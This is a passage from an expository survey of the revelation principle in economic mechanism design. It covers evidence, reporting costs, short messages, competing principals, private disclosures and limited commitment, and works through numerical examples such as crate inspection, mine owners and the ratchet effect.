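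The search is unnecessary if the evidence is normal, in Bull and Watson's term. Evidence is normal if each type has some maximal evidence, and any other type who can present it can also present everything else the first type can. This holds if people can hand over all their documents at once. If Y could present Q and R together, neither X nor Z could match him, whatever the principal's goal. With normal evidence, she can ask every agent to state his type and present all that he has. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, gives this as the basic revelation principle for evidence. Deneckere and Severinov (2008), in *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability*, also obtain an extended revelation principle for agents who can send any combination of the messages available to them.

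### Asking for evidence after the claim

If Y can present only one document, the principal may need more than one round. Suppose she wants b only for Y. She cannot achieve this with a single submission, because X or Z can also present whichever document Y presents.

Instead, she can hear the agent's claim first. If he claims to be Y, she tosses a coin and demands Q or R accordingly. Y can always comply and always gets b. X can comply only when she demands Q. If b is worth 1 to him, a is worth 0, and the penalty for failing to comply is worth −1, then he expects

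1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0

from claiming to be Y, which is no better than admitting to being X. The same goes for Z. The coin toss has to come after the claim, since X would happily claim to be Y if he knew that she was going to demand Q.

Deneckere and Severinov show that when a penalty of this kind exists for every agent, a mediator who requests evidence after the agents have made their choices can achieve everything attainable. When some agent has no such penalty, games in which the agents reveal their evidence gradually can achieve more, which they offer as a foundation for a theory of debate. Online sellers already ask for evidence after a claim. In an example from Ball and Kattwinkel, a buyer who claims to qualify for a special offer is sent to a portal, where he must answer identifying questions or provide a document such as a student ID.

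With two agents, the order of moves can matter even without a coin or a penalty. In a case with the same structure as an example by Bull and Watson, a tenant should get his deposit back unless he has damaged both the kitchen and the hall. He and the landlord know which rooms are damaged, but the adjudicator doesn't, and the landlord can show her a photograph of only one damaged room.

If both sides submit their cases simultaneously, the adjudicator cannot always decide correctly. Suppose that when both rooms are damaged, the landlord says so and shows a photograph of the kitchen. The tenant may falsely claim that he damaged only the kitchen, and to deter this lie, the adjudicator has to side with the landlord. But a landlord whose tenant really did damage only the kitchen could make the same claim with the same photograph, and she would wrongly side with him. The same problem arises if the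 landlord shows the hall instead.

She can always decide correctly if the tenant goes first. He says which room he damaged, and the landlord then shows the other room if it is damaged too. Bull and Watson prove that three stages are enough in general. The agents send private messages, receive private messages in return, and then present their evidence.

These stages resemble those in Myerson's 1982 model, in which each agent reports his type, hears a recommendation and acts. In *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023) treat presenting evidence as an action in Myerson's model, so his principle applies directly, even when the evidence is not normal or the reports violate the nested range condition.

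The outcomes a principal can achieve depend on whether she can oblige an agent to present a particular document. Suppose each of two types has his own document, and both also have a third document in common. Type 1 prefers outcome b and type 2 prefers outcome a, but the principal wants to give each the outcome he likes less. She can do so if a contract binds each type to present his own document. If the agent is free to choose, he may present the common document instead. Whether the principal responds with a, b or a lottery between them, at least one type gains by presenting it. A large enough fine for presenting the common document would deter both types, so Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz expect the difference between requiring a document and leaving the choice to the agent to disappear in most settings that allow payments.

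### Lies that cost something

John Harsanyi pointed out in 1967 that an unavailable option is equivalent to an available one with a prohibitive cost. Many real lies have a cost that is neither zero nor prohibitive. For example, a student can raise his test score with coaching, and a borrower can improve his credit score with a few tricks. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Reporting Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2016) lets each misreport have its own cost and makes truthful reports free. Partial verification is the special case in which every cost is either zero or infinite. A false report that binds the agent's later actions has a similar effect, as if acting inconsistently with the report had an infinite cost.

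Kephart illustrates the problem with a buyer who inspects a crate of produce. Here she is the principal, and the seller, who knows whether the crate is fresh, decent or rotten, is the agent. He can alter its appearance with dyes and scents, at these costs:

| True condition | To look fresh | To look decent | To look rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotten | 30 | 10 | 0 |

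A sale is worth 20 to the seller whatever the condition of the crate. The buyer wants to accept fresh and decent crates and reject rotten ones. If she accepts everything that looks fresh or decent, the seller of a rotten crate will spend 10 to make it look decent. She should instead accept only crates that look fresh. The seller of a decent crate will then spend 10 on dye to make the sale, while the seller of a rotten one won't, because he would have to spend 30. This rule gets the buyer exactly the crates she wants, but it works only because sellers disguise decent produce as fresh.

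Write c(t, t′) for the cost to type t of reporting t′. If the principal can't adjust payments to the agent, honest mechanisms are sufficient in general only under the following condition:

c(t, x) ≤ c(t, t′) whenever type t′ can report x at a finite cost.

This becomes the nested range condition when every cost is zero or infinite. The crates violate it, since making rotten produce look fresh costs 30 and making it look decent costs only 10.

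Payments can help. The buyer could accept decent-looking crates but charge the seller a fee of 10. The seller of a decent crate then does as well as he did when he bought dye, so he may as well be honest. The seller of a rotten crate would pay 10 to disguise it and 10 for the fee, which uses up the whole value of the sale. The buyer also collects the money that the seller used to spend on dye.

The same trick works in general if lying directly never costs more than lying in two steps:

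c(t, x) ≤ c(t, t′) + c(t′, x).

This is the triangle inequality. To see why it is enough, suppose type t′ reported x in the old mechanism. The principal now gives him the same outcome for an honest report and reduces his payment by c(t′, x), the cost he no longer bears. If type t imitates t′, he bears the cost c(t, t′) and loses c(t′, x) in payment. By the inequality, these add up to at least c(t, x), the cost of getting the same outcome by reporting x in the old mechanism. Type t chose not to do that, so he gains nothing by imitating t′ in the new mechanism.

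The crates violate the triangle inequality, since 30 is more than 10 + 10. The fee worked anyway because every seller valued a sale equally. Suppose instead that a sale is worth 25 to the seller of a rotten crate, who has no other customers, and only 12 to the seller of a decent one. Accepting only fresh-looking crates still works, because a sale is worth more than the 10 it costs to make a decent crate look fresh, but less than the 30 it costs for a rotten one. But no payments can now make both sellers honest. Let D and R be the payments for honestly presenting a decent and a rotten crate. The seller of a decent crate can make it look rotten for nothing, so he is honest only if 12 + D ≥ R. The seller of a rotten crate is honest only if R ≥ 25 − 10 + D = 15 + D, which contradicts the first condition.

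Kephart proves that, with adjustable payments, the triangle inequality is almost exactly the condition needed. It may fail for some t, t′ and x only if no chain of possible misreports leads from t′ back to t. The principal can then pay a bonus for honesty to t, and to any type that might imitate t to get it, without having to pay t′ more.

### When messages have to be short

In a direct mechanism, the agent's message must be long enough to name his type. An agent with a thousand possible types cannot do this with a single yes-or-no answer. Green and Laffont (1987) studied incentives under such limits in *Limited Communication and Incentive-Compatibility*.

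If the limit applies to each message, extra rounds help by letting the agent say more. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 types. Even when the total length is fixed, several short rounds can work better than a single long one, because a later question can depend on an earlier answer.

Suppose two buyers each value an item at 1, 2, 3 or 4, independently and with equal probability. The principal wants to give the item to whoever values it more, and each buyer can answer only one yes-or-no question.

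If they answer simultaneously, she cannot always succeed. Against a rival with value 2, a buyer with value 1 must lose and a buyer with value 3 must win, so buyers with values 1 and 3 must give different answers. The same is true of 1 and 4, and of 2 and 4. The only question that separates all of these pairs is whether the value is at least 3. But if both buyers say no, she cannot tell a buyer with value 1 from a buyer with value 2. At best she gets one of the sixteen combinations wrong, for an average value of 49/16.

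If she asks the buyers in turn, she can always give the item to one with the highest value. She asks the first buyer whether his value is at least 3. If he says yes, she asks the second whether his value is 4, and if he says no, she asks the second whether his value is at least 2. The second buyer gets the item if he says yes, and the first buyer gets it otherwise. The winner's value averages 50/16, the highest possible, and each buyer still answers only one question.

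Prices can give both buyers a reason to answer honestly. The second buyer can buy the item for 3.5 if the first said yes and for 1.5 if the first said no, so he says yes exactly when his value is above the price. The first buyer pays 1.25 for saying yes, whether or not he gets the item. Saying yes raises his chance of getting it from 1/4 to 3/4, which is worth half his value. That is 1.5 if his value is 3 and 1 if his value is 2, so he says yes only if his value is at least 3. If each buyer could give two yes-or-no answers, he could report his exact value, and one simultaneous round would be enough.

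## Several principals competing for the same agents, from 1999

An agent who deals with several principals at once has private information that his type doesn't cover. He has seen what all of them offer, while each principal knows only her own offer. In *Competing Mechanisms*, a survey of this literature, Peters describes shopping for a computer on Amazon. The site offered to add a two-year warranty for $77.99. He ignored the offer, went on to the shopping cart and found what looked like the same warranty for $56.99. He skipped the first offer because he had seen this pricing technique before. That decision depended on what he knew about the market, not on how much he valued a warranty.

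### Why a report of type is too little

Suppose two mine owners each decide whether to share their geological data with a consultant who works for both. Each cell of the table gives the payoffs of owner 1, owner 2 and the consultant, in that order. The owners' payoffs come from an example in Peters's survey.

| | Owner 2 shares | Owner 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 shares | 2, 2, 2 | −1, 3, 0 |
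| Owner 1 withholds | 3, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The consultant has only one type, so a direct mechanism is a fixed decision to share or withhold. Withholding earns an owner 1 more than sharing, whatever the other owner does, so both withhold and earn 0.

If each owner instead leaves her decision to the consultant, he tells both to share, which earns him 2. If owner 2 withholds instead, he tells owner 1 to withhold too, because he prefers 1 to 0. Owner 2 then earns 0 rather than the 3 she hoped for, so she does better leaving the choice to him. Both owners therefore earn 2, which they cannot do in any equilibrium with direct mechanisms.

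The simulation argument fails here because the consultant's message to owner 1 depends on owner 2's offer as well as on his type. If owner 1 replaces the consultant's choice with his equilibrium message, "share", she can no longer respond to changes in owner 2's offer. Preston McAfee suggested in 1993 that an agent's type should include his market information, though according to Peters he did little more than acknowledge the problem.

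### Agents who see only one offer

Rivalry between principals doesn't cause this failure by itself. Forges and colleagues study principals who interact without competing for agents, such as manufacturers who each sell through their own retailer. A retailer's profit depends on what the other manufacturer and her retailer do, but he sees only his own manufacturer's mechanism. His type is his only private information when he reports. So if we hold the other firms' behaviour fixed, the revelation principle for Nash equilibrium applies to each manufacturer as it does to a single principal.

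Each principal's incentive constraints still depend on the mechanisms the others choose, and Myerson's 1982 paper gives an example in which no set of direct mechanisms is stable because some principal always wants to change hers. Forges and colleagues show by example that when every principal announces her mechanism to all the agents, restricting the principals to direct mechanisms can rule out some equilibrium outcomes. This is what one would expect if the problem arises because agents know about rival offers.

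### Describing a rival's mechanism

Asking the agent to describe the other principals' mechanisms as well as his type leads to an infinite regress. A rival's mechanism may depend on what the agent tells the rival about the first principal's mechanism, which may itself depend on what he tells the first principal about the rival's, and so on. An ordinary description of these mechanisms would therefore never end.

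Epstein and Peters (1999), in *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms*, solved the problem with a language made up of payoffs. Peters's survey explains the idea with a small example, to which we can add numbers. Seller 1 can use mechanism a or b, and seller 2 can use A, B or C. The buyer's payoffs are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| b | 7 | 10 | 4 |

Seller 1 wants to know which mechanism seller 2 is using. She first asks the buyer for the highest payoff he could get if she chose between a and b to suit him. The answer is 10 for A, 10 for B and 4 for C, so an answer of 4 identifies C. To tell A from B, she asks what he could get if she had to use a mechanism that can produce that payoff of 4. Only b can, and under b he would get 7 if seller 2 is using A and 10 if seller 2 is using B.

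The buyer's answers don't depend on which mechanism seller 1 is actually using, or on the messages that either seller accepts. In general, the agent has to answer an infinite sequence of such questions. His answers and his ordinary type together form his universal type, and a mechanism in which he reports it is a universal mechanism. Any narrower class of mechanisms fits inside the universal class. An equilibrium of a model with a narrower class is robust, in Epstein and Peters's sense, exactly when it remains an equilibrium once the principals can use any universal mechanism.

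This restores a revelation principle in theory but is of little use for calculation. Pavan and Calzolari (2010) report in *Truthful Revelation Mechanisms for Simultaneous Common Agency Games* that the complexity of the language has kept universal mechanisms out of applied work. Peters, who helped invent them, agrees that they are too complicated to use.

### Menus for a single agent

Economists call it common agency when several principals deal with one agent. In this case the principals do not need messages. The consultant knows both owners' mechanisms when he sends his messages, and a message to owner 1 matters to him only because of the decision it leads to. Owner 1 can therefore replace the messages with a menu of the decisions they would have led to. The consultant can still reach every combination of decisions he could reach before, so he has no reason to choose differently.

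Peters (1999), in *Common Agency and the Revelation Principle*, proved that menus can reproduce the equilibrium outcomes of any set of mechanisms. He also proved that menu equilibria are weakly robust, meaning that if the principals gain access to further mechanisms, the agent can respond so as to preserve the original outcome. Martimort and Stole (2001), in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games*, obtained a similar result and called it the delegation principle. With a single principal, it reduces to the familiar observation that a seller can post a price list instead of asking buyers for their types.

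*Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2023) points out that a menu may need more items than the agent has types. The consultant has one type, but each owner's menu has two items. In equilibrium he never chooses "withhold", yet if owner 1 removed it, owner 2 could withhold without being punished. Economists call such unused items latent contracts. They make menus hard to work with, because listing what each type ends up with is not enough to find the right menu. *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026) notes that the menu theorems don't settle which menus arise in equilibrium or which items the agent chooses from them.

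As a compromise, Pavan and Calzolari propose that each principal ask the agent for his type and for the contracts he is choosing with the other principals. In the example, owner 1 asks the consultant what owner 2 will decide and then makes the same decision. The consultant answers honestly because he wants the two decisions to match. This avoids an infinite regress because owner 1 asks about owner 2's decision, not the mechanism that led to it.

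These mechanisms miss some equilibria. An indifferent agent may let his choice from one menu depend on items he turned down in another, or he may choose at random in a way that links the principals' decisions. Pavan and Calzolari doubt that this matters in practice. How much a buyer purchases from one seller may depend on how much he buys from another, but it would be odd if it depended on which of the other seller's offers he had rejected. They prove that the mechanisms miss no equilibria when there are two principals, no private information and no randomising. For the other cases they describe richer versions, in which the agent also names any principal who has departed from her expected offer, or in which the principal answers the agent's report with a set of contracts that the agent likes equally well.

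Pavan and Calzolari cite a 2003 result by Peters that single take-it-or-leave-it offers are enough under a "no-externalities" condition, which often holds when the principals influence the agent only by paying him.

### Recommendations from three or more agents

Menus don't work in general when there are several agents. In an example from Yamashita's *Recommendation Mechanisms and Mechanism Design with Multiple Principals, and Multiple Agents*, two manufacturers make the two components of a product. Each privately knows a number, 1 or 2, and consumers want the model whose number is the sum. A manufacturer whose number is 1 should make model 2 or model 3, depending on the other's number. He can't choose correctly from a menu because he doesn't know that number, so the retailer has to collect both reports and add them up.

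Having several agents also makes punishments more reliable. A lone consultant will punish an owner only if doing so is in his interest, and an owner who can use lotteries can exploit this. Suppose owner 2 shares with probability 0.9. The consultant still wants owner 1 to share, because that gives him 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 instead of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Owner 2 then earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, which is more than 2.

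Now suppose there are three consultants with the same payoffs, and each owner commits to following the majority's recommendation. If owner 2 changes her mechanism in any way, all three recommend "withhold" to owner 1. None of them can gain by recommending something else, because the other two would outvote him. Owner 2's lottery now earns her −0.9.

In a recommendation mechanism, each agent reports his type and recommends a direct mechanism. The principal runs a direct mechanism if all the agents, or all but one, recommend it, and otherwise takes a default decision. She learns from the recommendations whether a rival principal has deviated, but not what the rival did. Yamashita (2010), in *Mechanism Games With Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents*, proved that the principals can reach an outcome in a pure-strategy equilibrium if and only if the outcome is incentive compatible and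 gives each principal at least a certain threshold payoff. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem.

A folk theorem predicts very little. It would also be an equilibrium for the three consultants to recommend "withhold" to both owners every time. Peters concludes that competition in mechanisms can support collusion even in markets with many sellers and easy entry. One of his examples is a travel website that refunds the difference if a competitor cuts the price of a flight the customer has booked. This seemingly generous policy means that competitors can't win those customers by cutting prices.

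The threshold was controversial. It is the payoff a principal can secure when the others choose their mechanisms to minimize her payoff, she responds as well as she can, and the agents then play the equilibrium that is worst for her. Balázs Szentes objected with an example in which principal 1 gains 1 from principal 2 if their decisions match and loses 1 to her if they don't. Three agents want the decisions to match, and principal 1 makes the decision that most of them recommend. Whichever decision principal 2 commits to, the agents recommend the matching one, so she always loses 1. She could get 1 if principal 1's decision were fixed before she chose hers. This problem disappears if she can commit to tossing a coin, because the agents then can't know which decision to recommend and her expected payoff is 0.

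### Telling one agent and not the others

In all these mechanisms, the principals announce their rules publicly and tell the agents nothing else. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) allows private disclosures, in which a principal signals to one agent how her mechanism will respond to messages. Competing principals can benefit from these disclosures, but a single principal whose agents take no actions cannot, in line with the earlier result that early signals cannot help when reports are free.

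In their first example, the state is low or high with equal probability. Agents 1 and 2 know the state, and agent 3 doesn't. Each of two principals chooses "low" or "high". Principal 2 gets 5 if principal 1's decision matches the state and 6 if it doesn't, and principal 1 loses whatever principal 2 gets. Principal 2's own decision affects only the agents, who all receive the same payoff:

| | Principal 2 matches the state | Principal 2 misses |
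|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 matches the state | 8 | 1 |
| Principal 1 misses | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Without private disclosures, the agents can keep principal 2's payoff down to 5 whatever she does. Suppose she always chooses "low". In the low state, agents 1 and 2 want principal 1 to match, which gives them 8. In the high state, they want principal 1 to miss, which gives them 4.5 instead of 1. The agents therefore recommend that principal 1 choose "low" only if agents 1 and 2 both report a low state. In the high state, neither can then change the decision while the other is honest, so neither gains by lying. If principal 2 always chooses "high", the agents instead recommend that principal 1 choose "high" only if agents 1 and 2 both report a high state.

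Now suppose principal 2 chooses "low" with probability q greater than 1/2 and tells only agent 1 her decision. When the state is low and agent 1 hears "high", he gets 1 if principal 1 matches the state and 4.5 if she misses. He therefore wants exactly what principal 2 wants, and he stops taking part in the punishment. Under a rule that requires two reports of "low", he reports "high" and makes principal 1 miss.

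To hold principal 2's payoff to 5, principal 1 would have to ignore agent 1. Agent 3 doesn't know the state, so agent 2 would have to determine the decision alone. But he knows only that principal 2 probably chose "low". In the high state, his expected payoff if principal 1 matches is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 8, which is less than 4.5. He would therefore behave as if the state were low, and principal 1 would fail to match. Principal 2 gets more than 5 in either case.

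She must not also tell agent 2. If both agents know her decision, they can again use whichever rule suits it, and each agent's report can be checked against the other's.

Attar and colleagues put principal 2's guaranteed payoff at 5 + 1/6 or more, a figure that their formula approaches as q falls towards 1/2. Their proof treats the two principals' decisions as independent in each state, however, and agent 1's messages can link them. To allow for this, let x be the probability that principal 1 misses when the state is low and agent 1 has heard "high", and let y be the probability that she misses when the state is high. In the high state, agent 2 gets at most q + 8(1 − q) + 3.5y in equilibrium, and he could get at least 4.5 − 3.5qx by behaving as if the state were low. Equilibrium therefore requires

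y + qx ≥ 2q − 1.

Principal 2's gain over 5 is at least [y + (1 − q)x]/2. This bound is smallest when y = 0 and x = (2q − 1)/q, where it equals (1 − q)(2q − 1)/(2q). Choosing q of about 0.71 maximizes this amount, at about 0.086. Principal 1 can hold her to exactly this gain with a suitable mechanism and an equilibrium among the agents. Telling agent 1 in this way therefore guarantees her about 5.09, and she would need some other disclosure to secure the full 5 + 1/6. She can still guarantee herself more than 5, so some of the equilibria that recommendation mechanisms support don't survive private disclosures.

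Attar and colleagues suggest that an auctioneer may gain in a similar way by revealing her reserve price to only some bidders, as some auctioneers have begun to do.

### Signals that reveal nothing alone

Private disclosures can also make new outcomes possible. In the second example of Attar and colleagues, principal 2 chooses A or B, and principal 1 chooses one of four decisions. Both principals get 10 if principal 1 makes the decision shown below, and both suffer a loss otherwise. Only agent 2 knows the state, which is low with probability 1/4.

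| State | Principal 2 chooses A | Principal 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Decision 3 (agents get 3 and 3) | Decision 4 (agents get 7.5 and 7.5) |
| High | Decision 2 (agents get 3 and 9) | Decision 1 (agents get 7.5 and 5) |

Principal 1 needs to know both the state and principal 2's choice. The principals can't talk to each other, so the agents have to pass on the information. But agent 2 won't be honest if he knows that principal 2 has chosen A. In the low state, an honest report leads to decision 3 and gives him a payoff of 3, while reporting a high state leads to decision 2 and gives him a payoff of 5.

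He is willing to be honest if he knows only that principal 2 has chosen A with probability 2/3. In the low state, he then expects 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 7.5 = 4.5 from an honest report. A false report leads to decision 2 if principal 2 has chosen A, which is worth 5 to him, and to decision 1 if principal 2 has chosen B, which is worth 3.5. He therefore expects 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 3.5 = 4.5 from a false report. He is also indifferent in the high state. No other probability makes him willing to be honest in both states.

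The agents must therefore deliver principal 2's choice to principal 1 without learning it. Principal 2 does this by sending each agent a private number, 1 or 2. The numbers are equal if she has chosen A and different if she has chosen B. Each agent is equally likely to see 1 or 2 in either case, so he can't infer her choice from his own number. Both agents report their numbers to principal 1, who compares them and learns the choice. Neither agent wants to misreport. Agent 1, for instance, expects a payoff of 4.5 if he is honest and 2.5 if he isn't.

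Without private disclosures, no mechanism guarantees the principals a payoff of 10, however rich its messages. The two decisions would have to vary together, and only the agents' choice of messages could link them. Agent 2 could then break the link in the low state by choosing his messages to the two principals separately. Attar and colleagues show that he would gain from this unless his messages made no difference in the high state. But then agent 1 would control the outcome in the high state and could bring about decision 1 with B, which is worth 7.5 to him. Since the high state has probability 3/4, he would expect at least 5.625, more than the 4.5 he is supposed to get.

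Universal mechanisms therefore don't cover every case once principals can make private disclosures. The example also suggests that manufacturers could collude through the retailers they share without communicating directly.

### A new revelation principle

Attar and colleagues replace the universal type with an extended type: an agent's ordinary type plus the signals he has received from the other principals. Each principal sends the agents private signals, asks every agent for his extended type and then decides. They prove that this procedure can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any competing-mechanism game with private disclosures and sufficiently rich signals and messages. The principals don't need to choose their mechanisms at random, and the agents report truthfully as long as every principal offers her equilibrium mechanism. If a principal deviates, the agents may send other messages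 to punish her.

With two or more agents, one round of signals followed by one round of reports is also enough. This isn't obvious, because a principal might want to wait until she has heard what her rivals are doing before she reveals anything more. In the proof, each agent reports a complete plan for how he would have responded to every later signal. The principals then run the whole conversation for him, much as in the original simulation argument. (The theorem includes a technical limit on how complicated the agents' strategies can be, which Attar and colleagues consider harmless in practice.)

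To replace the later signals, the principals need a random number that none of them can manipulate and no agent can predict. Each principal draws a separate random number between 0 and 1 for each agent and tells it only to him. The agents pass these numbers on to the other principals, who add them all up and keep only the part after the decimal point, so a total of 2.37 becomes 0.37. No principal can influence the result, because the other principals' numbers make every value equally likely whatever she does. An agent can't predict it from his own numbers because he hasn't seen those of the other agents.

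This construction needs at least two agents, because a single agent would see all the numbers and could work out the result before reporting. Private disclosures serve no purpose in common agency, where there is no other agent to hide them from, but the timing of disclosure can still matter. The menu theorems cover mechanisms in which the agent sends messages and the principals then decide, but not those in which the principals reveal their menus in stages. Attar and colleagues report that some outcomes are possible in equilibrium only if the principals disclose information about their menus gradually, citing an example in a 2025 paper with Renault, *Gradual Resolution of Uncertainty in Common Agency*.

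## A principal who cannot commit to her later decisions, from 2001

A seller has limited commitment when she can commit to today's terms but not tomorrow's. Tomorrow she will charge whatever suits her then, so she has to allow for those later terms today, much as she would allow for a competitor's. Limited commitment arises when contracts run for a year at a time, when the parties can renegotiate, or when the principal makes a decision that no court could check.

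### How an honest answer changes tomorrow's price

Suppose the seller's working item is again worth 3 or 1 to the buyer, with equal probability. She can sell it on Monday or on Tuesday, and both sides value a gain on Tuesday at 0.9 of the same gain on Monday. If she can commit to both prices, she charges 3 on both days and earns 1.5. But a buyer who declines 3 on Monday has shown that the item is worth only 1 to him, and on Tuesday she would like to sell it to him for 1. Doval and Skreta (2019) point out in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* that a committed seller must be able to hold her price even when both sides know they could gain from a lower one.

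Suppose the seller can't commit on Monday to Tuesday's price, and she asks the buyer for his type on Monday. If he says "1" and she believes him, she charges 1 on Tuesday, so a type-3 buyer could gain 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 1.8 by saying "1". To keep him honest, she can charge him at most 1.2 on Monday, so she expects to earn 1/2 × 1.2 + 1/2 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.05.

The seller earns more if she learns less about the buyer's type on Monday. Suppose she offers the item at 3 that day and a type-3 buyer accepts half the time. A buyer who declines is then type 3 with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. Given this probability, she expects 1 on Tuesday whether she charges 3 or 1, so she is willing to charge 3. A type-3 buyer then gains nothing by waiting and is therefore willing to randomise on Monday. The seller's expected revenue is 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.425.

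Under the simulation argument, the mechanism would ask the buyer his type instead of making this offer. If he says "3", the mechanism tosses the coin for him and sells him the item at 3 on heads. If he says "1", nothing happens on Monday. Monday's outcomes are the same as before, but the seller now knows his answer. After "1" she charges 1 on Tuesday, so a type-3 buyer lies. The original proof assumed that a message m leads to an outcome g(m) whoever sends it. Here, Tuesday's part of the outcome depends on what the seller infers from the message, and she infers more from an honest report than from a refusal to buy.

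When a seller deals with the same buyer repeatedly and cannot commit to her later prices, there may be no terms that make every type of buyer report honestly. Suppose she has one item to sell on Monday and two more on Tuesday, the buyer is equally likely to value each item at 3 or at 1, and delay doesn't matter. If a type-3 buyer reports "1" on Monday, she will charge 1 per item on Tuesday and he will gain 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. If he reports "3", she will charge 3 and he will gain nothing on Tuesday. To get an honest report from him, she must therefore make Monday's terms for "3" worth at least 4 more to him than the terms for "1". But the Monday item is worth only 2 more to type 3 than to type 1, so a type-1 buyer would gain at least 4 − 2 = 2 by reporting "3" and buying nothing on Tuesday. The seller does better to ask for no report, sell to both types at 1 on Monday and charge 3 per item on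 Tuesday, which earns her 1 + 1/2 × 6 = 4 on average.

Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) traces the resulting failure of the revelation principle to a 1985 paper by Freixas and colleagues and a 1988 paper by Laffont and Tirole. The effect can also occur when the buyer's values change over time. In the model of *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021), it removes all the gains from adjusting prices over time, however persistent the values are, but it need not appear if the values are negatively correlated or the goods are substitutes.

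### One agent who is honest some of the time

Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, worked out how much of the principle still holds when the principal commits to only some of her decisions. She makes the rest as she pleases after seeing the agent's message. With a single agent, she still needs no more messages than there are types, and telling the truth is still an optimal strategy for every type. However, the agent may lie with positive probability. If we read "accept" as "3" and "decline" as "1", the type-3 buyer above lies half the time by saying "1".

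The proof works with the principal's posterior beliefs. Suppose there are two types with a prior of 0.5, and three messages that lead to posteriors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The middle message is unnecessary, because using the other two with probabilities 4/7 and 3/7 also gives an average posterior of 0.5. If every type's probability of sending a given message is multiplied by the same factor, the posterior after that message stays the same, and so do the principal's later decisions. The agent sends only messages he was already willing to send, so his payoff doesn't change.

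If the principal would lose by dropping a message, she would gain by shifting the probabilities slightly in the opposite direction. Bester and Strausz therefore restrict the result to efficient equilibria, in which she cannot gain without changing the payoff of some type of agent.

### Why two informed agents need a third message

This argument can fail if somebody else cares about the decision. *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Evans and Reiche, 2007) describes an example that Bester and Strausz published in 2000. The principal chooses a number. Her ideal is 0 if agent 1 is type 1, and it is 2 if he is type 2. His own ideal is 0.5 if he is type 1 and 1.5 if he is type 2. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen number and their ideal. Agent 2 has no private information, always wants 1 and loses ten times the square of the distance.

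With three messages, each type of agent 1 can identify himself half the time and otherwise send a neutral message, after which the principal chooses 1. The principal's expected payoff is then −0.5 and agent 2's is −5. With two messages, agent 1 could always identify himself, which would give the principal 0 but agent 2 −10. If he revealed nothing, the principal would get −1 and agent 2 would get 0. Every equilibrium with two messages is worse for either the principal or agent 2 than the equilibrium with three.

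Evans and Reiche show that allowing payments solves this problem. If agent 1 reveals nothing, the joint payoff of the principal and agent 2 is −1 instead of −5.5, so agent 2 can pay the principal in advance to accept the two-message mechanism. The earlier proof then works with this joint payoff in place of the principal's own. The proof covers every case in which only one agent has private information.

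This result doesn't extend to two informed agents. In Evans and Reiche's example, each agent is type *a* or *b*, independently and with equal probability. The principal can take an action tailored to both agents' types, or a compromise tailored only to agent 2's type. The right tailored action earns her 1, and the right compromise earns her 3/4. If she tailors her action to the wrong type of agent 1, she loses 1, so she compromises unless she is at least 7/8 sure of his type.

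Agent 2 gets 1 from any tailored action meant for type *b*, whatever his own type, so he is tempted to claim to be *b*. He loses 2 from a compromise meant for the wrong type. He is therefore honest only if the principal compromises often enough, and she does that only if agent 1 leaves her in doubt.

With three messages, agent 1 names his type half the time and says "no comment" otherwise. If agent 2 is type *a* and claims to be *b*, he gains 1 half the time and loses 2 the other half, so he is honest. The average payoffs are:

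| | Principal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She tailors (half the time) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| She compromises (half the time) | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 5/4 |

The overall total is 13/8, or 1.625. With only two messages, agent 1 cannot say "no comment". To create doubt, type *a* has to say "a" every time, and type *b* has to say it at least one time in seven. (The roles can be reversed.) The principal then tailors her action at most 3/7 of the time, and the total is at most 11/7, or about 1.57. In all other two-message equilibria the total is below 1.5. Transfers can't make up the difference, because they only move money between the players.

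### A device between the agent and the principal

Two possible reports would be enough in this example if a machine received them, passed on agent 2's, and replaced agent 1's with "no comment" half the time. *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (Bester and Strausz 2003, journal version 2007) studies such devices with a single agent. He reports privately to the device, which then draws a message with probabilities that the contract specifies, and the principal sees only that message. By Myerson's 1982 argument, the agent can report his type honestly because the device can garble the report as he would have done.

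In their example, an employer commits to a wage for each message but chooses the speed of work y afterwards. Two types of worker are equally likely. Type 1 produces 10y − y² and bears a cost of y²/5, and type 2 produces 10y − y²/4 and bears a cost of y²/6. If the employer believes that the worker is type 1 with probability p, she sets y = 20/(1 + 3p). Her payoff after wages depends on what she learns:

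| What the employer sees | Speeds she sets | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 27.2 |
| An honest report | 5 or 20 | 26.25 |
| A report from a worker who says "2" half the time if he is type 1 | 5 or 10 | 27.5 |
| A message from the best device | 5 or 13.3 | 28.7 |

Honest reports are worse for the principal than no reports, because once she knows that a worker is type 2, she cannot commit to any speed other than 20, and she has to pay him for it. Her highest payoff without a device is 27.5, which she gets when type 1 chooses his message at random.

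The device always sends "2" for a type-2 worker. For a type-1 worker, it sends "1" about 80% of the time and "2" otherwise. The wages are about 6.0 after "1" and 31.2 after "2", so a type-1 worker gains 1.0 after "1", loses 4.0 after "2", and breaks even on average. He would never choose to send "2" himself. A worker who randomises must find both messages equally good, but one who reports to a device only has to prefer his own lottery over messages to the other type's. (He must also stay after an unfavourable message, unlike a buyer who can leave before paying.)

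Bester and Strausz show that if the types can be ordered by how much they dislike what the principal decides, such as the work she assigns, a device for n types never needs more than 2n − 1 messages and often needs only n.

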